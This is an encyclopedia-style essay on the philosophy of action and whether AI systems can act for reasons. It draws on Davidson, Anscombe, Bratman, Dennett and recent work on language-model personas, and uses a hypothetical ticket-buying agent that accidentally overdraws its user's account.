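# Can Artificial Intelligence Systems Act for Reasons?

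## What makes an event an action and what a reason consists of

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what someone does and what merely happens to them. An agent is anything that can act. Philosophers of action have mostly studied human beings, and sometimes other animals, but the same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People say that a program refused a request or bought the wrong train ticket. Refusing and buying are actions, so whether the program literally did either depends on what an action is. On the most widely held view, to act is to do something for a reason, and a reason consists of two mental states, a desire of some kind and a belief.

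Discussions of action usually start with Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what is left over if one subtracts the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives a common reading of the question, while noting that others contest it. On this reading, some risings of an arm are actions and some are not (a sleeper's arm may jerk up when someone tickles them), and theаim is to identify what the actions have that the other movements lack. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all looked for it in a desire or an act of will that causes the movement. Ferrero's *Intention* sets out a difficulty with acts of will. If the act of will is itself an action, it needs the same explanation as the raising of the arm, but if it is not, the explanation rests on something more obscure than what it was meant to explain.

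### Davidson's account of reasons

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave what is now the standard account of how a reason explains an action. He argued that a reason explains an action by showing us what the agent saw in it, the feature that the agent wanted, prized or thought dutiful. Davidson called this kind of explanation "rationalisation", without the everyday sense of an excuse made up afterwards.

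To act for a reason, an agent must have what Davidson calls a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and must believe that this action is of that kind. Davidson counts desires, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and public or private goals as pro-attitudes, so long as they are directed towards acting in some way. A pro-attitude can last a lifetime or a few seconds, and it need not amount to approval. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing.

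The pro-attitude and the belief together make up the primary reason, but people seldom mention both. A sailor who says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing has stated only her belief, and her listeners infer what she wants. Someone who says a man cheated his son "out of greed" has indicated roughly what the man wanted, and listeners have to work out what he believed.

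British philosophers used the term "pro-attitude" in the 1930s and 40s to discuss the meaning of "good", before Davidson used it in 1963. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Pro-Attitude*, argues that it has been ambiguous ever since. It can cover both wanting something and liking it. People tend to want what they like, so the difference is easier to overlook in them than in a machine, which might rate one outcome above another without having anything that moves it to bring about the better-rated one. Davidson's account requires the kind of state that can move an agent to act.

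The pro-attitude is also more general than the deed. Someone who turns on a light does it at one moment and in one particular manner, but indefinitely many other acts of turning it on would also have satisfied the want. The belief connects the general want to the particular deed, and the want and belief can serve as premises of a practical syllogism: any act of mine that lights the room has something desirable about it; this act will light the room; so this act has something desirable about it. Davidson offers the syllogism as an analysis of what it is to have a reason, and the agent need not have gone through its steps. So the fact that a system prints no deliberation before it produces an output does not by itself show that it lacks a reason. The syllogism's conclusion provides little justification, since it shows only that there was something to be said for the deed from the agent's point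 of view.

Davidson claims not only that the action made sense given what the agent wanted and believed, but also that the primary reason caused it. The second claim was the contentious one in 1963, because many of his contemporaries held that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

Davidson's main argument is that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, yet not do it for that reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man called Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip. If Larry went for the haircut, Davidson holds that this is true because the haircut pair caused him to go and the cream soda pair did not.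 Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to explain the word "because" in "he went because he wanted a haircut", a problem that has become known as Davidson's Challenge.

A. I. Melden argued that reasons cannot be causes, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and the intention to signal a turn is part of the idea of intentionally signalling one. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between the events themselves. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun's shining and the burn are still distinct. Others objected that causes require laws, and that no reliable law connects wants to actions. Davidson agreed that there is no such law, but thought that some law must cover each case, perhaps in quite different terms. The laws behind a catastrophic hurricane, for example, do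 not contain the words "hurricane" and "catastrophe". Similarly, the law covering a human action might be neurological, chemical or physical.

That reply is relevant to a quick argument that a computer's output cannot be an action because electronics and arithmetic fully account for it. If Davidson is right, an event with a complete physical explanation can also be explained by reasons, in people and in anything else that has reasons. Melden had worried that an agent whose conduct has causes is a "helpless victim" of them. Davidson saw no ground for this, since some of the causes are the agent's own beliefs and attitudes. The quick argument does not settle whether a computer has beliefs and attitudes.

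Set out in full, and following the arrangement in Speaks's notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004), an agent does something intentionally only if there is some feature F such that

1. the agent has a pro-attitude towards actions with feature F,
2. the agent believes that this deed has feature F, and
3. the pro-attitude and the belief cause the agent to do it.

Speaks points out that Davidson's "only if" gives necessary conditions but not sufficient ones, because a reason can cause the behaviour it favours by such an odd route (a deviant causal chain) that the behaviour is not intentional.

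### One event, several descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions, rather than four actions.

The man wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it. This primary reason rationalises what he did under the description "flipping the switch". It does not rationalise the same event under the description "alerting the prowler", since he did not want to warn anyone and did not know there was anyone to warn. The event is therefore intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second. Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras, who is Polonius, but it does not follow that he intentionally kills Polonius.

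It is less clear whether illuminating the room is intentional. If the man wanted to see his furniture, then he lit the room intentionally. But Ferrero imagines an electrician who flips the switch only to show that the circuit works. She can predict that the room will light up but does not care whether it does. Davidson's formula does not settle whether she illuminates the room unintentionally, as she might alert a prowler she had never heard of. Many effects of AI systems may likewise be foreseen but not wanted, if these systems foresee anything.

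In a later essay, "Agency", Davidson proposed that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what they did was intentional under some description. Suppose someone spills a cup of coffee. If they mean to spill the coffee, they do so intentionally. If they mistake the coffee for tea and tip it out on purpose, they spill the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still their action because the same event was an intentional emptying of the cup. If another person jogs their hand, the spill is not their action. An action can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, but it remains an action however one describes it.

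Mistakes therefore count as actions. A person who misreads a sign is reading it and trying to get it right, even though, strictly speaking, nobody can misread a sign on purpose. If an officer torpedoes and sinks the *Bismarck* believing it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is still his action.

The same reasoning applies to a program that goes wrong. Suppose a user asks an AI system to clear out a folder of temporary files, and the system deletes the user's photographs along with them. Even if the system did not mean to delete the photographs, the deletion may still have been its action. If there is some description, perhaps "emptying the folder", under which the system did something intentionally, then deleting the photographs was an unintentional action. If there is no such description, the case is closer to the jogged cup, and calling it a mistake *by the system* is only a manner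 of speaking.

An action can be described in terms of its effects, so moving a finger can also be described as alerting a prowler. Tracing these descriptions back from the effects ends at what Davidson calls a primitive action, one the agent does not do by doing something else. He suggests that all primitive actions are bodily movements, if the term is broad enough to include standing still, deciding and computing. Ferrero notes that this helps with failures. If the switch is stuck, the man has not flipped it, but he has still intentionally moved his finger. It is not obvious what a program's primitive actions would be.

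Some philosophers, such as Alvin Goldman, instead count alerting the prowler as a second action, which the intentional one generates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes both ways of counting actions, and on both, an unintentional action depends on an intentional one.

### Anscombe's question and the direction of fit

Davidson took the idea of actions under descriptions from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she identifies intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application" (quoted in O'Brien's *Actions and questions*). In this sense, the question is a request for the agent's reason for acting. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "Why?" question, but with a cause rather than a reason. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that"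 denies that the question applies, while someone who replies "For no particular reason" accepts that it applies but has little to say in answer.

Anscombe's example is a man working a pump whose water source someone has contaminated. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping water. He is pumping water to refill the supply of a house, and he is refilling the supply to poison the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of the same event, and the series runs from means to ends. Anscombe then changes the case so that the man knows about the poison but says that he did not care about it and was only doing his usual job. She holds that this sort of answer would not make the poisoning intentional, and she goes on to ask whether a man can determine what his intentions are just by what he says they are.

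Anscombe's test is easy to misapply to chatbots. The test is whether there is a reason to be asked for. A chatbot asked why it gave some answer will nearly always offer a reason in a grammatical sentence, but a sentence beginning with "because" does not show that there is one.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, which she called practical knowledge. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues that Davidson agreed with her more than most readers suppose. Both certainly held that intentional action is the basic notion and that it is closely tied to acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the standard conception of action. The standard *theory* adds Davidson's claim about causes, so someone can accept the conception and reject the theory.

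*Intention* is also the source of the usual way of telling beliefs from desires. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has made an error and should correct the list. If the shopper's list doesn't match, he should change what is in the basket, not the list. Philosophers now say that the lists differ in "direction of fit", a phrase that became current after *Intention*, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) indicates. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are meant to match the world, while desires are like the shopper's because the world is meant to come to match them.

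An inquirer can therefore look in a machine for a state that changes when the world does, and for another that stays fixed while the machine changes the world. But this test is incomplete, because the shopper's list is a shopping list by virtue of what the shopper means to do with it, not what is written on the paper. Likewise, someone who says that a number in a computer's memory is "meant" to match the world still has to explain who or what means it to.

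### Intention as a third state

In 1963 Davidson thought that wants and beliefs were enough to explain acting with an intention. On this view, saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only redescribes his going in terms of his reason, and the word "intention" doesn't refer to any further state of James. Davidson later gave this view up. Looking back on his essays, he wrote that he had expected the notion of intending to do something in the future to be simple, but that it turned out to be the hardest of all and perhaps the basic one.

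Michael Bratman, from 1987 onwards, went furthest in developing the view that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires. I may want clean teeth and believe that this requires a dentist, yet go months without seeing one because I have not formed an intention to go. For Bratman, intentions settle questions about what to do. A person may think Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally good for a holiday and still have to pick one. Once they have picked, they stop deliberating and start booking hotels. The intention has to be reasonably stable for this to work, since there is no point in booking a room if one expects to change one's mind. Many philosophers of action now accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. In the usual version of this view, though, the desire and the belief cause the intention, which then causes the movement, so anyone who wants to show that a machine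 acts for reasons must still find a belief and a pro-attitude in it.

### "Agent" in computer science

Engineers use the word "agent" in another sense. The standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A mathematical function can describe the agent's behavior by mapping the sequence of inputs so far ("percepts") to the next output (an "action").

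This definition is sensible for designing systems, and it is deliberately undemanding. Russell and Norvig remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They present the notion as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

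The definition of an AI agent as a function from inputs to outputs cannot settle the philosophical question, because it takes the word "action" for granted and counts any output as one. A table that pairs percept sequences with outputs would satisfy the definition, and so would a human being. The definition does not mention the features that Davidson and Anscombe thought distinguish actions from other events. In Davidson's example of flipping a light switch, such a function would record that the finger moved, but not under which description, if any, the movement was intentional. Inferring "this product acts" from "this product is an AI agent" therefore equivocates on the word "agent", even if the conclusion is true.

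### Four kinds of system

Arguments about machine action keep returning to a few examples, and it helps to know how each of them works.

The simplest example is a thermostat. In the old mechanical kind, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes an electrical contact, which turns on the heating. When the room reaches the temperature on the dial, the strip straightens and opens the contact. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any truth in saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder than that.

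The next example is a program that learns to play a game by reinforcement learning. At each turn, it receives a description of the position and selects a move, at first almost at random. When it wins or scores, it receives a reward, which is a number, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that it becomes more likely to make the kinds of moves that tended to precede high rewards. After enough games, it may play better than any human. The programmers supplied the rules, the reward and the training procedure, but not the strategy.

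A chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface. A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Its developers first split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training slightly adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Formally, it reduces the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. To produce new text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again.

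A network at this stage continues documents. Given a letter of complaint, it may well add another paragraph of complaint when the user wanted a reply. Making it into an assistant takes further training. Developers typically start by training the network to predict the assistant's side of sample conversations in which the assistant responds as they would like. Then they use reinforcement learning. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and its scores become the reward. In another, an automatic check supplies the reward, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Many models also learn in this way to write out some working before they answer. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, so the input text is what changes from one conversation to the next.

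A tool-using agent is the same sort of model with software around it. When the model writes text in a prescribed format, the software carries it out as a command, such as running a search, editing a file, sending a message or paying for something. The software then adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. This repeats, sometimes for hours, until the model writes that the job is finished or something stops it. If a user asks for a train ticket to Leeds, the purchase happens because the model wrote a line of text that a program executed. A person who bought the ticket would have wanted to get the user to Leeds, or at least to do what the user asked, and would have believed that the ticket was for the right train.

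## Which event is being judged, and whose action it would be

Suppose a user gives a tool-using agent her bank card details and tells it to get her to Lyon by noon on Friday as cheaply as possible. The agent searches booking sites, compares the fares and buys a non-refundable train ticket for 41 euros. Her account holds only 30 euros, so the purchase overdraws it. Most people would say the agent bought the ticket. Whether it literally did so depends on which event we mean and what "the agent" refers to.

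### Five descriptions of the purchase

One could report what happened in at least five ways:

- Computer chips computed activations, the temporary numbers that pass through a network as it processes text.
- The model emitted a string of tokens.
- The software around the model called a purchase function.
- The agent bought a ticket to Lyon.
- The agent overdrew the user's account.

The tokens led to the function call, the call to the sale, and the sale to the overdraft. Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for stretching the description of an act to include its effects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

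If the agent had a primary reason, it was presumably a pro-attitude towards getting the user to Lyon cheaply and on time, plus a belief that buying this ticket would do that. This reason would rationalise "buying a ticket to Lyon", and also "calling the purchase function" if the agent believed that was how to buy one. It would not rationalise "overdrawing the account". If the agent had no access to the balance, overdrawing the account resembles alerting the prowler. If the agent had read the balance a minute earlier, it is more like the electrician who knows that the room will light up and doesn't care. Either way, overdrawing the account would be something the agent did, if it bought the ticket intentionally.

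A single token is too small to be a plausible action. Which token comes out depends partly on chance, and it is hard to think of a reason for emitting one token except as part of the whole command. The command is the closest thing here to the movement of the finger on the light switch.

The activations are an even worse candidate. Computing them is a cause of the command, and the accordion effect extends an action only to its effects. When a woman reaches for a light switch, neurons fire in her brain, but she has no pro-attitude towards their firing and may never have heard of neurons. The firing is part of how she moves her arm, not a separate action. If her wants and beliefs are physical states, they are also part of that neural activity, so producing all of it for a reason would require an earlier want, then one before that, and so on. The same goes for a network. It may be true that the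 agent "just multiplied matrices", but nobody would expect the event to be intentional under that description.

Some of what happens before the purchase is a better candidate for action, because not all actions are bodily. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, contrasts deliberately thinking a problem through with having the solution come unbidden while one's mind wanders. Suppose that the agent, before buying, writes out that the coach costs 29 euros but arrives at ten past one, so the 41-euro train is the cheapest way to arrive by noon. This could be described as "working out the cheapest way to arrive by noon", which is something someone might do for a reason. Wong sees no reason in principle why a machine could not have this sort of mental agency without first having bodily agency, although humans and other animals have bodily agency first.

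However, written reasoning does not prove that anyone thought anything through. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) leaves open whether a model treats such text as the assistant's thinking or merely as a computation that helps generate the assistant's reply. If it is merely a computation, the text is closer to neurons firing than to deliberate thinking.

A contrast between normal running and malfunction, which even a washing machine has, also isn't enough to show that a system acts. If a faulty memory chip made the agent buy the ticket twice, we might say that the second purchase happened to it. But Wong points out that distinguishing learned outputs from those caused by a circuit glitch doesn't show that the system is active, in any substantial sense, when it works properly.

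### Whether the machine can act at all

Wong separates two problems. The problem of action is to say which of a system's behaviours are exercises of its agency and which merely happen to it. The problem of agenthood is to say whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of action because they had healthy adult humans in mind, whose ability to act was rarely in doubt. It is in doubt for infants, machines and many animals, and Wong argues that in such cases the problem of agenthood comes first. If a system cannot act, none of its behaviour is an exercise of agency, so there is no point in asking which of its purchases are.

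We don't have to fully settle whether a system is an agent before asking which events are its actions. Wong accepts that deciding whether a system is an agent requires some idea of which of its central behaviours would count as its actions. And if Davidson is right, one event that is intentional under some description is enough to make the system an agent, so the ticket purchase could itself be evidence of agenthood. But Wong's argument rules out assuming that the purchase must be either the machine's action or something that happened to it, since the machine may have bought the ticket only in the sense in which a volcano destroys a village.

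Wong finds two approaches to agenthood in the literature. The architectural approach resembles a physiologist's. It starts from clear cases of agents, asks what internal organisation enables them to act, and looks for something similar elsewhere. Wong puts Davidson and Anscombe here, since they require a capacity for reasons. He also includes theories that require the central nervous system to control a movement (as it doesn't in a reflex), and theories that require agents to be self-sustaining living things, or at least to be organised like them. The behavioural approach resembles that of a field biologist who meets an unknown species and can only watch it and interact with it. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, is behavioural. So is Daniel Dennett's proposal to ask whether we need to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system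 to make sense of what it does.

Wong thinks neither approach is sufficient. The architectural approach tends towards chauvinism. A language model has no nervous system, but this shows only that it differs from the agents we started with. The behavioural approach tends to find too many agents. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people will attribute agency even to animated geometric shapes. Wong argues that people would withdraw the attribution if they found nothing inside the system that could plausibly support it. If the Lyon agent turned out to be replaying a recording of a human's booking that happened to fit the request, few people would still call the purchase its action.

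Wong tried both approaches on ChatGPT. He cited an experiment in which people judged the model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans. But he was sceptical about ChatGPT's agency, partly because it did poorly on ARC, a set of puzzles that tests abstract reasoning. This reason is now much weaker, because later models score far higher on puzzles of this kind. Higher scores do not address his other reason, which was that researchers did not understand how the architecture produces the behaviour.

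### Weights, instances and threads

If something other than a human bought the ticket, the trained weights are the easiest candidate to rule out. They are a file of numbers, and the same file serves everyone who uses the product. While the agent was buying the ticket, other copies of the file may have been helping other users with unrelated tasks. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that numbers do not compute anything until hardware runs them.

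A running instance of the model does compute, but it may not last long enough to have a reason. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes at length the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who observes that one step of a conversation might run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Birch concludes that the persisting companion or assistant is an illusion. This matters for the ticket because a primary reason consists of a pro-attitude and a belief, and the instruction arrived some minutes before the fare came up. If a machine in Virginia had the pro-attitude and a machine in Texas had the belief, neither machine had the primary reason.

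In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers proposes a candidate that avoids this difficulty. He argues that users interact with a virtual entity tied to a thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which a customer can rely on even though no single piece of hardware realises it throughout. In the Lyon case, the instance that writes the purchase command receives the whole record, including the instruction and the fare.

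Birch replies that the record is only text, and that a doctor who inherits a colleague's notes does not continue the colleague's mental life. Keeling and Street answer that two runs of the same model are more like two doctors who are exact duplicates, including their memories. Birch's point may not matter much for action, though, because acting for a reason requires less continuity than being the same person over time. A doctor who reads in the notes that a patient needs penicillin, and gives it, acts for a reason no matter who wrote the notes.

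Congdon has a different worry, that "the thread" might name the coherence readers find in the text and not any one thing that produces it. Some models send successive tokens through different parts of the network, and two different models could even write alternate tokens. Congdon has not tried this but expects that the text would still be coherent. He also points out that after a user tells an assistant to behave as a Python interpreter and output only code, it is unclear whether the same interlocutor is still there.

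Chalmers calls his virtual entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He means only that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires, and he says this standard is easy to meet, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat meets it. So the thread is where to look for the agent that bought the ticket, but this doesn't settle whether there was one.

### The character and the role-play view

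Many people would say that the agent was the assistant itself, the polite and helpful personality that talks to the user, rather than a file or a thread. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give the best-known account of this personality in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that a language model continues text, so when it gets a script with a part for a helpful assistant, it produces the lines that such a character would probably say. The character can have beliefs and goals, but in their view the underlying model has none, nor any agency of its own. They describe it as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the parts the model plays.

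Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot maintains a range of characters consistent with the text so far, unlike an actor who has studied one part. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then has the chatbot regenerate it, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits everything it has said, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot could easily avoid this by writing the object down in hidden notes. Agents that buy tickets often keep such notes, and once "take the 41-euro train" is in them, it constrains what comes next.

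An actor who plays a murderer kills nobody, but an actor who puts real money into a real ticket machine while in character does buy a ticket. The actor also has their own reasons for buying it, such as keeping the scene going. On the role-play view, there is no such actor behind the assistant. If the assistant's output results in a real ticket purchase, then on this view either the character bought the ticket or no one on the AI's side did.

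Shanahan and colleagues saw that tools complicate their view. If a chatbot has access to a bank account, they wrote, its role-played actions can have real consequences, and the difference between acting for itself and playing the part begins to look "a little moot". Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, goes further, finding little to distinguish role play from the real thing when an assistant plans and makes purchases for a user: "Real emails are sent, real items are purchased." He allows that such an agent fulfils its intentions and meets its goals, but denies that it has any needs or desires of its own, even a desire to help.

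This concession matters more than it seems to, because Davidson's notion of a pro-attitude is broad enough to include goals. If the agent literally has the goal of getting the user to Lyon, it has the pro-attitude that a primary reason requires, whether or not it also has needs. But we can't infer that it has this goal from the real consequences of what it does, since a falling rock does real damage without having any goals.

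The 2023 paper was also about base models, which are trained only to predict text, and it warned that further training might break down the distinction between the model and its characters. Marks and colleagues consider current assistants. They distinguish the language model, the character it portrays (which they call the Assistant) and the whole deployed system, and ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency". On one view, the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. On another, it is like an operating system running a simulation in which the Assistant is a person. *The persona selection model*, a short statement of the same theory by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that users talk "not to the AI itself but to a character". But in their longer paper, Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour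 the character explains.

Keeling and Street argue that the character a chatbot plays has a mind. They first consider a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. You can predict the game by ascribing wants to the queen, but you can predict it at least as well from what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen should behave, and this also covers the moments when she drops the part. So there is no need to count the queen as an extra mind. They claim that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta, because the model has no coherent psychology apart from the character. They also deny that the character is just a projection by the user, like Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people separately predicting Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree, whereas two people predicting whether an assistant would refuse a request could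 both check their guesses against what it does.

The comparison with Wilson is effective against the claim that users make the whole thing up. The rest of the argument depends on interpretationism, the view that to have a mind is to be well explained by having mental states ascribed to you. Keeling and Street say they are not defending that view. They also place the character in the interaction between user and model, each of which models the other. That account fits a long conversation better than it fits the Lyon agent, which got one sentence from its user and then dealt with booking sites.

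### The whole system

The remaining candidate on the machine's side is the model together with its software, tools and accumulated text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), an earlier paper by Shanahan, recommends considering the bare model and the surrounding system separately. It denies that a simple question-answering system has beliefs, properly speaking, but allows that the idea of a whole system having them at least makes sense. Shanahan's follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), adds that the word "belief" can be used with less caution as a system gains more ways to interact with the world. A plain chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water, whereas the Lyon agent can check the fare again and change its plan if the price has gone up.

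The whole system is the best candidate for what made the purchase, provided that "the system" means this run of it, with this user's instruction in its input. That run took in the request, found the fare and sent the payment. The model alone could not have paid, and nothing in the payment software alone would have led to the choice of Lyon. The character may still be the best guide to how the system will behave, just as someone's personality is a guide to what they will do, even though the person, rather than the personality, performs the action.

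### Whether the user did it with a tool

One might object that none of this is necessary, because the user bought the ticket herself, using the agent as she might use a telephone or a web browser.

The user intentionally gave an instruction, wanting a ticket and believing that the instruction would get her one. By the accordion effect, the purchase and even the overdraft are also things she did. But this doesn't show that the machine did nothing. If she had given the same instruction to a human assistant, we could say that she had booked a train to Lyon and also that the assistant had booked it. The instrument view is a complete account only if the machine is more like the telephone than the assistant, and the user's part in the purchase doesn't settle whether it is.

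Her reasons leave part of the purchase unexplained. She had no belief about the 41-euro train, since she had never heard of it, and she had no view on whether the ticket should be refundable. Her primary reason rationalises "getting a ticket to Lyon" but not "choosing this train over the coach". This gap leaves room for the machine to have had a reason, but it does not show that it had one, or that the choice was someone else's action. When a thermostat turns on the heating at 3:12 a.m., its owner has no belief about that moment either, and few people conclude that the thermostat acted for a reason.

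Staff at the company that made the agent may have intended to build a product that buys train tickets, but none of them had heard of this user or her Friday appointment. The event was therefore not intentional on the company's part under the description "buying her a ticket to Lyon". The company might still be liable for the overdraft, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for what the dog has chewed, but liability alone does not make the purchase the company's action.

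A milder version of the objection grants that machines act but only on behalf of people, so that their agency is parasitic on human agency. Wong replies that a parasitic agent is still an agent, and we would still have to say what its agency consists in. (Whether its goals are really its makers' is a separate matter.)

### Evidence about the wrong candidate

With this many candidates, it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. For example, the claim that a language model only predicts tokens is about how the model produces text. It doesn't show that a system that uses the text to compare fares and pay for one cannot have wanted to save the user money. People just as often make the opposite mistake, and conclude from the assistant's statement "I wanted to keep the cost down" that the model has a standing desire to save people money. The statement is at most evidence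 about the assistant in that conversation. *On the functional self of LLMs* reports that models give different answers about their goals and values when they have to answer in a format that their assistant training did not cover.

Congdon's strongest objection to quasi-beliefs has a similar fault. He notes that telling a model to play a villain can invert its apparent beliefs at once, and he doubts that anything so easily displaced counts as a psychological state. This is good evidence that the model has no single set of beliefs across all conversations, but weaker evidence about a particular thread. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in a comment on the blog pauldfr, suggests that talk of personas and role play may come from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model, when we should be assigning them to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. On that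 approach, the villain and the travel assistant are different agents, so their disagreement is unsurprising.

Evidence about one candidate can also apply to another, but this has to be argued for. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), treat questions about internal representation as primarily about the language model, and questions about dispositions to act as primarily about the chatbot. They move between the two because a chatbot works by sampling from a language model. That is a fair reason to think that a representation of train fares inside the model could guide what the Lyon agent does. It does not justify saying that the model, stored on a server before any user has written to it, wants to go to Lyon.

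## Whether the usefulness of ascribing beliefs and desires shows that a machine has them

The easiest way to predict what the Lyon agent will do is to assume that it wants to get the user to Lyon by noon on Friday as cheaply as it can, and that it knows the coach arrives at ten past one. If so, it will buy the 41-euro train ticket. People who reason like this will often be right, even if they know nothing about neural networks. The desire and belief they ascribe to the agent make up a primary reason. But a description can be useful for prediction without being true, and philosophers have argued for half a century about whether this one is true.

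### The three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one predicts the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious for a computer, and people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine will do what it was designed to do and works out the move from the program. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without caring whether they run on a battery or a spring.

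Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict from the design stance, that is, from how the programs were designed. An opponent's best hope of predicting a program's move was to work out which move would be most rational for a player that wanted to win and knew the position. Dennett called this the intentional stance. ("Intentional" here describes states that are about something, as a belief may be about trains. It does not mean "on purpose".) In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) makes the same point about AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lee could not base his predictions on how the program worked, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do.

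Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a way to predict what a system will do. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor then expects the system to do whatever furthers those desires in light of those beliefs.

His rule is to ascribe to a system, as beliefs, all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. By this rule, the Lyon agent believes that the coach arrives at ten past one, because a booking site has returned that time and the time matters for the deadline. It has no belief about the user's bank balance unless it has looked the balance up. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. If the site was showing last year's timetable, for example,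 the agent's false belief about the coach results from its true belief about what the site displayed.

When ascribing desires to people, one starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever they believe will get them these things. One also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate as it makes mistakes.

Language lets us ascribe much more specific desires, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette. But Dennett warns that putting a desire into words can make it look more precise than it was. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. This warning applies even more to chatbots than to people, because most of our evidence about what a chatbot wants comes in sentences.

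Predictions from the intentional stance are coarse. A typical chess position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and the stance may not narrow the choice any further. Similarly, one can predict that the Lyon agent will choose the train, but not how it will word its message to the user. Dennett counts this as a strength, because a prediction that ignores the details still holds when they change.

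As Dennett notes, a man must want to stay dry for his standing under a tree to show that he believes it is raining. An interpreter who is free to choose any desires can therefore find beliefs to fit any behaviour. The "ought" in the procedure is meant to prevent this by requiring the interpreter to settle the beliefs and desires from the system's situation, before seeing what it does.

### From a convenient assumption to a real pattern

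In 1971 Dennett thought that doubts about whether the chess computer *really* had beliefs were misplaced. He had defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the predictions are the same whether we call these states beliefs or "belief-analogues". Taking this stance towards the computer was a practical decision, and a player who refused to take it would have to accept losing the game. Dennett also thought that explanations of this kind were incomplete as psychology, because they take the system's intelligence for granted. The theorist must still explain that intelligence by finding mechanisms that are not themselves intelligent. A reader of the 1971 paper could easily conclude that a machine's beliefs are a convenient fiction.

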